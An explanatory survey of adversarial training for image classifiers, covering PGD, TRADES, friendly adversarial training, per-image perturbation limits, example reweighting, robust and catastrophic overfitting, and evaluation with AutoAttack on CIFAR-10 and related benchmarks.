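# Selecting and weighting examples in adversarial training

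## What is adversarial training, and how is robustness measured?

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to keep giving the right answer when an image has been slightly changed to fool it. Someone who knows an ordinary network's parameters can compute faint pixel changes that make it mislabel an image it had classified correctly. In a typical case from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the simplest known attack cut a network's accuracy on handwritten digits from 99.2% to 6.4%. Adversarial training produces such altered images during training and fits the network to them in place of the originals. The standard version gives every altered image equal weight, and a good deal of later work weights them unequally.

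An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, to make a model misclassify it. The *perturbation limit*, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed to any colour value of any pixel. These values run from 0 to 255, and the usual limit for small colour images is 8/255, so each value may move up or down by at most eight levels. In symbols, the perturbation δ must satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Papers on training call every perturbed copy an adversarial example, even if the model still classifies it correctly.

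### Logits, loss and margin

A classifier gives each class a score, its *logit*, and predicts the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the true class $y$ receives:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y .$$

The *logit margin* is the true class's logit minus the largest logit of any other class, $z_y - \max_{k \ne y} z_k$. It is negative when the model misclassifies the input. Take a picture of a cat and a model with three classes:

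| | Cat logit | Dog logit | Frog logit | Probability of cat | Loss | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.0 |
| Perturbed image | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.33 | 1.10 | −0.5 |

Loss and margin usually move together, but only the margin has a fixed value, zero, at which the prediction changes. With three classes, a loss of 1.0 means that the correct class, cat, has a probability of 0.37. The prediction is right if dog and frog split the remainder evenly, but wrong if dog alone gets 0.5. Multiplying the original logits by ten leaves the prediction unchanged, but raises the margin to 10 and reduces the loss to about 0.00005. The gradient of the loss, which most attacks follow, also nearly vanishes.

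### The training objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimum over the model's parameters θ of an average of worst cases. For $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ it reads

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that gives the highest loss (the inner maximum), and the trainer chooses parameters that keep that loss low (the outer minimum). Each image's loss has the same weight, $1/n$.

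Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so training relies on approximations. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It takes one gradient step:

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big).$$

Every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the full limit, in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were a linear function of the input, this would be the exact answer. It isn't linear, and projected gradient descent (PGD) copes with the curvature by taking several smaller steps of size α and recomputing the gradient at each:

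$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\big)\Big).$$

The clipping pulls any pixel that has strayed too far back to the limit. PGD-10 means ten such steps. (The name says descent, though the attack climbs the loss.)

N-FGSM, the noisy single-step variant from de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, first adds random noise η to the image and then takes one step from there:

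$$x' = x + \eta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\eta), y)\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-k, k]^d .$$

The defaults are $k = 2\epsilon$ and $\alpha = \epsilon$, with no clipping around the original image. A pixel can therefore end up $3\epsilon$ from its original value, or 24/255 when the limit at test time is 8/255. De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as data augmentation rather than part of the attack, so they see no reason to clip it.

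In each step of PGD training, with the settings that Mądry and colleagues used for small colour images, the program draws a batch of images (128 is a common size) and gives each a random starting perturbation within the limit. Then, seven times, with the network's parameters fixed, it computes the gradient of each image's loss with respect to its pixels, moves every pixel by 2/255 in the direction of its gradient's sign, and clips the result. It then updates the parameters as in ordinary training, using the gradient of the average loss on the perturbed images. The program discards the perturbations after each step, so the next time an image is drawn, the attack starts afresh against a network that has since changed.

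This last update may not lower the worst-case loss, because the worst perturbation changes as the parameters change. Danskin's theorem guarantees that it does when the function is smooth and the maximum is exact. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that neither condition holds here, and they justify the procedure by showing that the adversarial loss fell steadily in practice. The procedure needs seven attack passes and one update pass, whereas ordinary training needs one pass and FGSM training needs two.

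### TRADES

Many later methods start from a different objective, TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split a model's error under attack into two parts: the inputs it gets wrong anyway, and the inputs it gets right but which lie within ε of a decision boundary. TRADES gives each part its own term:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big) \Big].$$

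The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is a penalty for predictions that change under attack, and it compares the model's output on the perturbed image with its output on the clean one, not with the label. The attack changes accordingly, since it now looks for the perturbation that moves the prediction furthest. (It has to start from a slightly jittered copy, because at the clean image itself the gradient of the penalty is zero.)

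The factor β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, controls how much weight training gives to robustness relative to accuracy on clean images. On a ResNet-18, increasing β from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.3% to 81.7%.

### Measuring robustness

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unperturbed test images that a trained model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack with a stated limit on perturbation size. Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and SVHN (digits from house numbers), with residual networks such as ResNet-18, PreActResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-28-10 and WideResNet-34-10.

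Interpreting a robust accuracy requires knowing which attack was used, because a better attack may succeed on images where that one failed. Every robust accuracy measured by attacking a model is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and how tight the bound is depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues reported four accuracies for one CIFAR-10 model: 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. Without the attack names, the FGSM and PGD-20 figures would seem to describe different models.

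More steps don't always fix this. PGD normally follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, but that gradient is almost zero when a network's logits are very large. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that this happened at nearly every pixel for one published defence. Dividing its logits by a constant, which changes no prediction, made PGD work again.

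Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that leaves the user nothing to tune:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and climbs the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm on a loss built from differences of logits, divided by another such difference so that the scale cancels out, and aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
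- Square Attack, a random search that needs only the model's output scores and no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran these attacks on 49 deterministic models from published papers. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten points. Results differed most between attacks for a CIFAR-10 model that had 89.48% accuracy against the first attack on the list and 0.00% against all four. The drop for TRADES was relatively small, from a reported 56.43% to 53.08%.

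AutoAttack has since become the common yardstick. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, around it. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 defended CIFAR-10 models there at a limit of 8/255, averaging 87.5% clean and 53.4% robust accuracy; the most robust reached 93.6% and 75.28%. Those top figures are a poor benchmark for a new training rule, though, because leaderboard entries differ in network size and many of the leaders train on huge sets of synthetic images. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, held the network (ResNet-18), the data and the schedule fixed on CIFAR-10:

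| Training method | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.2% | 43.0% | 42.5% | 37.3% | 1,996 s |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 47.8% | 1,941 s |
| PGD | 85.4% | 48.4% | 46.3% | 44.3% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 7,027 s |

Weight averaging means testing a running average of the parameters instead of their latest values. The benchmark also uses it for the single-step methods, so the fair comparison for N-FGSM is with the last row, not the third. For every method here, accuracy is four to six points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-10. Because the size of this drop varies between methods, a one-point lead under PGD-10 is weak evidence that a new method is more robust.

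### Robust overfitting and catastrophic overfitting

Measured robustness also depends on when in training the model is tested. Long training rarely hurts test accuracy in ordinary deep learning, but in adversarial training, robust accuracy on test data falls while robust accuracy on training data still rises. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) named this effect *robust overfitting* in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. On CIFAR-10, their model's robust accuracy under PGD-10 peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate and ended at 48.6%. They saw the same decline on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that many of the images involved remain easy for the model when unperturbed, so clean performance gives little warning of the decline. Researchers disagree about which training examples cause it.

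The simplest defence is to keep the checkpoint that does best on held-out data. With that change alone, Rice and colleagues got 43.2% robust error from plain PGD training, about the same as the published 43.4% for TRADES, which had looked like a clearly better algorithm. Anyone comparing two methods therefore has to state whether the results come from the best checkpoint or the last.

*Catastrophic overfitting* is a different failure, and a much faster one. It strikes single-step training: robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly collapses, on the training images too, while the model goes on resisting the single-step attack it trained on. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) gave it the name in *Fast is better than free*. Their FGSM-trained model scored 85% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.00% under a 50-step PGD attack, and starting the FGSM step from a random point raised the second figure to 44%.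 De Jorge and colleagues found that this fix gives way as the perturbation limit grows, and they designed the stronger, unclipped noise of N-FGSM to hold where it fails. (The FGSM row in the table above escapes a zero only because Pan and Yao keep the best checkpoint, from before any collapse.)

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes an FGSM run on CIFAR-10 in which accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a repeat run with more frequent checkpoints, most of the fall happened within 75 batches, while clean accuracy rose throughout. A three-step PGD attack did not detect the collapse, and robust accuracy measured with it rose to 86%. Images with the smallest logit margins before the collapse tended to lose robustness first, and the order was broadly similar in a second, independently trained network.

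## Why treat adversarial examples unequally?

The standard objective gives every training image the same weight, $1/n$. In *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue that even a network that fits every clean training image is too small to fit all the perturbed copies, so its limited capacity should go to the images that most shape the decision boundary. Their method, GAIRAT, therefore gives those images larger weights.

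### The capacity argument

An ordinary ResNet-18 easily learns to classify every clean CIFAR-10 training image correctly. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues trained networks of several sizes against PGD-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, for 100 epochs each. Error on the perturbed training images hardly ever reached zero, and adding many more parameters lowered it by only a small factor. They then varied the limit from 1/255 to 16/255 for ResNet-18. Small increases in the limit raised the error on perturbed training images considerably, and at 16/255 the network had difficulty fitting even the clean images.

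Their explanation is that adversarial training has to smooth the network's output around every image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so the box of permitted perturbations around it has $2^{3072}$ corners, and the network has to predict the correct label throughout the box.

Networks may not be short of capacity, though. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, at 8/255 without regularisation, and it classified almost all the perturbed training images correctly under PGD-10. With TRADES the figure was 99.65%. When they replaced every label with a random one, which requires a far more complicated boundary, TRADES still reached 99.55%. Plain PGD training failed on random labels, even with still larger networks, but it worked when they started from the clean loss and phased in the adversarial loss.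 Dong and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to unstable gradients. Both methods fell short on true labels only at 32/255.

The two sets of results are compatible. Dong and colleagues' TRADES network, which is much larger than a ResNet-18, fitted 97.28% of the perturbed training images even with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and random cropping and flipping. So the shortfall is real for a mid-sized network on an ordinary training budget, but it isn't a general limit on what networks can fit. A closer fit also doesn't make a better model. The run that reached 99.65% on training images reached only 37.47% on test images, compared with 49.16% for the regularised run.

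GAIRAT's second argument doesn't depend on capacity. As training goes on, more images become hard to attack, with a sudden jump when the learning rate first drops. The few images that are still easy to attack then make up a small part of each average, and Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues think the rest outweigh them.

### Distance from the decision boundary

"Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training" calls an image "attackable" if PGD needs few steps to make the network misclassify it and "guarded" if PGD needs many. The number of steps is a proxy for the image's distance from the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. A small shift of the boundary can change the prediction for an image close to it but not for a distant one.

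To check the link, they took a ResNet-18 partway through adversarial training, drew 1,000 training images from each class and plotted their logits in two dimensions. Most attackable images lay near the border between two classes, and most guarded ones lay far from it. This is fairly weak evidence, since the logits and the step counts come from the same network and ought to agree.

The idea has a precedent in the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. Only the points at the edge of the gap, the *support vectors*, determine where the boundary goes. Training without the other points would produce the same boundary.

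### The weighted objective

Weighting means multiplying each example's loss by its own factor $w_i$ before averaging:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1 .$$

Setting every $w_i$ to 1 gives back standard adversarial training. GAIRAT computes $w_i$ from the number of PGD steps, so that the weight never rises with distance from the boundary. A positive factor doesn't change which perturbation maximises the loss, so the attack stays the same. The weights matter only when the parameters change:

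$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where η is the learning rate.

Take a linear model with two classes and two parameters, θ = (2, 0.5), and suppose that its logit margin on an input $x$ is $m = \theta \cdot x$. The loss is then $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and one example moves the parameters in the direction of $x$, scaled by $1/(1+e^{m})$. Let the perturbed copy of image A be (1, 0), with a margin of 2, and that of image B be (−0.5, 1), with a margin of −0.5. The model gets A right and B wrong, and the two images pull the first parameter in opposite directions. One step with a learning rate of 1 gives:

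| Weight of A | Weight of B | Change in θ | Margin of A afterwards | Margin of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (−0.10, 0.31) | 1.90 | −0.14 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | (−0.23, 0.50) | 1.77 | 0.11 |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | (0.03, 0.12) | 2.03 | −0.39 |

Extra weight on B corrects B's prediction in one step but reduces A's margin. Extra weight on A reverses the direction in which the first parameter moves.

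### The blocking effect

Even with equal weights, B has about five times A's influence, because the scaling factor $1/(1+e^{m})$ is 0.62 for B and 0.12 for A. Cross-entropy already weights misclassified inputs more heavily, so it's fair to ask why anyone would add further weights.

Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues describe a *blocking effect* in adversarial training. In ordinary training the inputs don't change, so a large loss reliably marks an input that is misclassified or close to the decision boundary. In adversarial training, the attack searches for the altered copies with the largest loss, and the network learns to prevent those large losses. This makes the size of the loss a poorer guide to which examples matter, so GAIRAT counts attack steps instead.

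Dong and colleagues trained two networks independently with PGD and ranked all the training images by each network's adversarial loss. The two rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, so the loss still sorts images consistently under adversarial training. If there is a blocking effect, it presumably narrows the gaps between losses but leaves their order mostly intact.

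Even if training images should be weighted unequally, the larger weights may not belong on those near the boundary. Ge, Li and colleagues, in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, scored each CIFAR-10 training image by the probability that the network gave its true class under attack, averaged over epochs. They then trained with TRADES and partway through changed the robustness penalty β for only the 30% of images with the highest scores or the 30% with the lowest. Raising β on the high-scoring, easily fitted images improved robustness more and reduced clean accuracy less than raising it on the low-scoring ones, which are the kind GAIRAT emphasizes.

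### Copies, selection and weights

Some methods that treat examples unequally change which perturbed copy of an image the network trains on. Friendly adversarial training, for instance, can stop the attack as soon as the network makes a mistake, and other methods vary the number of attack steps or give each image its own perturbation limit. Selection changes which inputs are kept in a training step, and weighting changes how much each input counts. A method can combine these approaches, as GAIRAT does when it adds its weights to friendly adversarial training.

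Dropping an example is formally the same as giving it a weight of zero. But a small weight can have a very different effect in practice from a weight of zero, as the main theoretical objection to weighting shows.

### Do the weights fade?

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks, without any attack, to tell CIFAR-10 cats from dogs, weighting one class over the other by up to 256 to 1. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs this effect had disappeared for most weightings. After a majority vote over nine random seeds for each weighting, networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, while networks that differed only in their seed agreed on 78%. Removing images from one class had a lasting effect that weighting the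 loss to compensate did not undo.

The reason lies in the shape of the loss. For a well-classified example the weighted loss is roughly

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m - \ln w)},$$

so a weight of 256 works like subtracting 5.5 from the margin. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can always lower the loss further by scaling up its logits. The margins keep growing, and a fixed 5.5 matters less and less. In the linear case the boundary approaches the widest-gap separator, the same one that a support vector machine finds, whatever the weights.

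Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, worked out how fast this happens for a linear model on separable data, meaning data that the model can classify without error. Up to a constant factor, the distance between the model's direction after $t$ steps and the widest-gap direction $\theta^*$ is at most

$$\frac{\log n + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, w) + M}{\gamma^* \log t} .$$

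Here $\gamma^*$ is the widest margin, $M$ is the largest weight allowed, and $p^*$ is how much each example contributes to the separator, with support vectors contributing more. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the mismatch between $p^*$ and the weights. The weights affect only the numerator, so they can change how fast training converges but not which separator it converges to. The bound is smallest when the weights match $p^*$, which gives some support to GAIRAT's preference for points near the boundary. The bound also shrinks very slowly, since halving it requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. A good choice of weights could therefore matter throughout any realistic run.

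GAIRAT's weights change during training, and Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) extended the objection to such weights in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (ERM, empirical risk minimisation, is training with equal weights). If each weight settles at some positive value, linear models reach the same solution as with equal weights, and so do very wide networks trained with a squared loss. Regularisation helps only if it is strong enough to make the fit to the training data clearly worse. Zhai and colleagues assume that training is not stopped early and that every weight stays above zero. Selection does not meet the second condition, because it gives some examples zero weight. The argument also does not cover choosing a different perturbed copy of each example, because that moves the data points that determine the separator.

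*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) covers the early phase of training, which these limits leave out. In one experiment, a small network was trained on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. With equal weights, it separated the two large classes by step 40 and the two small ones only at step 183. With larger weights on the small classes, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In the paper's simplified model of such a network, training ends at the same solution with either weighting.

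### Does the objection apply to adversarial training?

All this depends on whether the network fits its training data. Xu and colleagues showed that the weights do help determine the final solution when no linear model can separate the data. The attack keeps moving the data, but that alone is not enough to make the weights matter. For a linear model, the worst-case margin is $\theta \cdot x - \epsilon\|\theta\|_1$, which doubles when the parameters double, so the scaling argument should still hold if the model can classify every perturbed copy correctly.

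By that test, the objection is strongest for a large, unregularised network trained for a long time, like the one that fitted nearly all of Dong and colleagues' perturbed images. It is much weaker for the usual experiments, which use a ResNet-18 with weight decay and often keep the best checkpoint from partway through training. Byrd and Lipton found that weight decay preserved some of the effect of example weights, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers and is standard in residual networks. In GAIRAT's own runs, a ResNet-18 trained with its weights made more errors on perturbed training images, and fewer on test images perturbed by PGD, than one trained with equal weights, so the weights clearly still had an effect.

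Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting*, trained networks on 5,000 images of cats and 50 of horses from CIFAR-10, raising the relative weight of a horse image from 1 to 200. In ordinary training, larger weights on horses reduced accuracy on cats only slightly. In adversarial training, raising the weight from 1 to 150 increased robust accuracy on horses from 0% to about 50% but reduced it on cats from 100% to about 50%.

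Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the network separates the classes. In a plot of the networks' internal features, the two classes mixed far more after adversarial training. They also analysed a linear classifier on two overlapping bell-shaped clusters, one with $K$ times as many examples as the other. Giving the smaller cluster a weight of $\rho$ shifts the boundary in proportion to $\log(\rho/K)/S$, where $S$ measures how well separated the clusters are. The worse the separation, the further a given weight moves the boundary, and the more accuracy the larger class loses when the smaller one gains.

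## Which perturbed copies of an image should the model train on?

For each image, standard adversarial training uses the most damaging copy the attack can find. Other methods use a different copy, often a milder one, or make several copies and keep only some.

### Stopping the attack early

PGD keeps perturbing an image even after the model misclassifies it. Suppose the third of ten steps moves a picture of a bird across the decision boundary into the deer region. The remaining seven steps push it further in, until it is among pictures of real deer. The model then has to learn different labels for neighbouring points. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Jingfeng Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) call this *cross-over mixture* and attribute to it much of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training.

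To show the effect, they plotted the seventh-layer output of a small eight-layer network in two dimensions, using two CIFAR-10 classes, birds and deer. The clean images formed a separate group for each class. The PGD-20 copies overlapped heavily, while copies from an attack that stopped as soon as the network misclassified the image overlapped much less. The network had just been warmed up on clean images and had little defence, so the plots probably show the overlap near its worst.

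Their method, friendly adversarial training (FAT), replaces the inner maximum with a constrained minimum. Among the permitted copies that the model gets wrong by at least a set amount ρ, it looks for the one with the lowest loss:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \arg\min_{\|x'-x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'), y_i\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L\big(f_\theta(x'), y_i\big) - \min_k L\big(f_\theta(x'), k\big) \ge \rho .$$

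With cross-entropy, the left side of the constraint is the highest logit minus the true class's logit, so the constraint means the logit margin must be −ρ or lower. If no permitted copy fools the model, FAT uses the copy with the highest loss, as standard adversarial training does.

In practice FAT approximates this with a version of PGD called PGD-K-τ, where K is the maximum number of steps and τ is the number of extra steps allowed after the first mistake:

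1. Start from the clean image.
2. Check the model's prediction. If it is wrong and τ is zero, stop and return the current copy.
3. If it is wrong and τ is above zero, reduce τ by one.
4. Take one PGD step, clip the result to the limit, and return to the check, until K steps have gone by.

Here is what that does to three images when K is 10:

| Image | Steps taken, τ = 0 | Steps taken, τ = 2 | Steps taken, standard PGD-10 |
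|---|---|---|---|
| Model resists all ten steps | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Model first errs after step 3 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Model misclassifies the clean image | 0 | 2 | 10 |

With τ = 0, training uses the clean version of any image that the model already gets wrong (last row).

Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues justify the change with an upper bound on the error rate under attack. The bound adds the average ordinary loss on clean images to the average loss on one perturbed copy of each image. If any permitted copy fools the model, the second average uses the lowest loss among the copies that do, plus ρ. Otherwise, it uses the highest loss among all permitted copies. The bound doesn't need the highest loss in the first case because an image counts as one error however far across the boundary the attack can push it. Bounds that always use the highest loss are looser. However, a tighter bound may not give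 a better training method, and plain FAT doesn't directly minimise the clean-image term because it trains only on the perturbed copies.

The choice of τ matters more than the theory suggests. On a small network and a ResNet-18, with five runs per setting, clean accuracy fell steadily as τ rose from 0 to 10, while robust accuracy rose until around τ = 2 and then levelled off. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues therefore choose τ from 0 to 3. In their main runs, they start at 0 and raise it during training.

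FAT also saves computation, because many attacks end early. The saving shrinks as the model becomes more robust, because PGD needs more steps to fool it. These extra steps make the copies stronger automatically, whereas the designers of earlier "curriculum" methods had to decide when to move from weak attacks to stronger ones.

These are the main results on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255 at test time. The C&W column shows results under a PGD attack that maximizes the difference between logits instead of the cross-entropy loss.

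| Network and method | Training limit | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-32-10, standard | 8/255 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| WideResNet-32-10, FAT | 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| WideResNet-32-10, FAT | 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 8/255 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| WideResNet-34-10, FAT with TRADES | 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
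| WideResNet-34-10, FAT with TRADES | 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |

Compared with standard adversarial training, FAT gains two points of clean accuracy with no loss of PGD-20 accuracy, or four points of PGD-20 accuracy if the training limit doubles. But the figures for standard training come from earlier papers and are low. Rice and colleagues got 56.8% under PGD-10 from standard training by keeping the best checkpoint, whereas FAT's numbers are for the last epoch. The gain over TRADES is much smaller. At one training limit, FAT adds 1.7 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.6 points under PGD-20. At the other, it loses half a point of clean accuracy and gains half a point under PGD-20.

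FAT's ability to train at larger limits is better supported. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, standard training broke down when the limit passed about 15/255, while FAT with τ of 0 or 1 did not. But above about 19/255, accuracy under the C&W attack fell for both methods, even where FAT's accuracy under PGD held up. Jingfeng Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the attacks used in training and testing. The discrepancy is a reason to be careful with any result based on PGD alone, and Zhang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack.

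### A separate limit for each image

Early stopping in effect gives each image its own perturbation limit, since a copy that took three steps has moved less than one that took ten. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, set such limits explicitly. They point to a CIFAR-10 bird whose 8/255 box also contains images of deer, so training a classifier to label the whole box "bird" must lower its accuracy on deer. Other images are far from any other class and could have a limit well above 8/255.

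Their method stores a limit $\epsilon_i$ for every training image. In each epoch it tries PGD at a slightly larger limit, and keeps that limit if the model still predicts correctly. If not, it tries the old limit, and if the attack succeeds there too, it moves to a slightly smaller one. It then blends the result with the stored value so that the limits change gradually. Every image has the same limit for about the first ten epochs, because a new network guesses at random and the limits would otherwise collapse. Images that the model misclassifies without any attack contribute only their clean loss, as in FAT with τ = 0.

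On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, this raised clean accuracy from 83.20% to 87.26% and reduced accuracy under PGD-1000 from 42.36% to 41.16%. Standard training with a smaller limit also trades robustness for clean accuracy, so Balaji and colleagues trained standard models at every limit from 1/255 to 8/255 and found that their method beat the resulting curve. On CIFAR-100 both changes were larger: 55.11% to 63.90% clean, and 19.91% to 17.11% under attack. (Training without any attack still gives 94.21% and 74.88% with the same network, so most of the cost in clean accuracy remains.)

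The ImageNet results, for a ResNet-50 trained with a standard limit of 16/255, show where the clean accuracy comes from. The attacks target a randomly chosen wrong class, which makes them easier to resist.

| Limit at test time | Standard | Per-image limits |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50.99% | 62.71% |
| 4/255 | 50.89% | 61.52% |
| 8/255 | 49.11% | 54.63% |
| 12/255 | 44.71% | 39.90% |
| 16/255 | 35.82% | 22.72% |

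Per-image limits made the model more robust to small perturbations but less robust to large ones. A user who cares about perturbations up to the full 16/255 would be better off with standard training.

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, arrive at per-image limits from the geometry. They define an image's margin $d_\theta(x, y)$ as the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the model's prediction to a wrong one. This is a distance in pixel values, unlike the logit margin. MMA (max-margin adversarial) training tries to increase it directly:

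$$\min_\theta \sum_{i \in S^+} \max\{0,\; d_{\max} - d_\theta(x_i, y_i)\} \; + \; \beta \sum_{j \in S^-} L\big(f_\theta(x_j), y_j\big).$$

$S^+$ is the set of images that the model classifies correctly, and $S^-$ is the set it misclassifies. The objective encourages a larger margin for each image in $S^+$ until the margin reaches $d_{\max}$, after which the image no longer contributes to the objective. Each image in $S^-$ contributes its ordinary loss.

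The margin is hard to increase directly because it has no simple gradient. Ding and colleagues prove that reducing the loss at the shortest successful perturbation, with a suitable step size, increases the margin. Finding that perturbed copy of the image and training on it is therefore enough.

The same analysis gives an argument against a fixed limit. If the limit equals the image's margin, standard training increases the margin. If the limit is smaller, training increases a lower bound on the margin, which is still useful. If the limit is larger, training only increases an upper bound, and the margin can shrink. For example, if an image has a margin of 3/255 and the training limit is 8/255, an update can reduce the loss at 8/255 while the boundary moves closer to the image, from 3/255 to 2/255.

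For each image that the model classifies correctly, MMA does the following:

1. Run PGD with a limit equal to the margin stored for the image last time.
2. Draw a line from the clean image through the PGD copy, and search along it by repeated halving for the point where the prediction changes.
3. Store the length of that perturbation as the new margin.
4. If it is below $d_{\max}$, add the copy at that point to the training batch.

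The final loss for these images is one third clean loss and two thirds loss on the copies. Without the clean loss, the loss around each image became so flat that the boundary was hard to find with PGD.

Ding and colleagues tracked the margins of 500 training images, measured as straight-line distance. After standard adversarial training with a perturbation limit of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA. Standard training had also pushed the margins of some already safe images past 2.5. The theory also fits a failure of standard training at large limits. With a limit of 24/255, it produced a model with 10.9% clean accuracy, about the same as guessing, but increasing the limit from zero over the first 50 epochs gave 58.4%.

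MMA's advantage is small at ordinary limits. With $d_{\max}$ at 32/255, it reached 84.36% clean accuracy and 47.18% at 8/255 under a large combined set of PGD attacks, while standard adversarial training reached 85.14% and 46.47%. TRADES did better at 8/255, with 84.92% and 52.92%. MMA overtook TRADES only from 16/255 upwards, with 18.91% against 18.23% at 16/255. MMA's main benefit is that nobody has to guess the right training limit. All these tests predate AutoAttack.

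### Checkpoints along a single step

Choosing how far to perturb an image has a different purpose in single-step training, where it can prevent catastrophic overfitting. Kim, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, examined images along the line between a clean image and its FGSM copy. After catastrophic overfitting, the model classified both endpoints correctly but misclassified some images between them, which they call *decision boundary distortion*. A single-step attack always moves the full distance, so the model never trains on these intermediate images, and a multi-step attack easily finds them.

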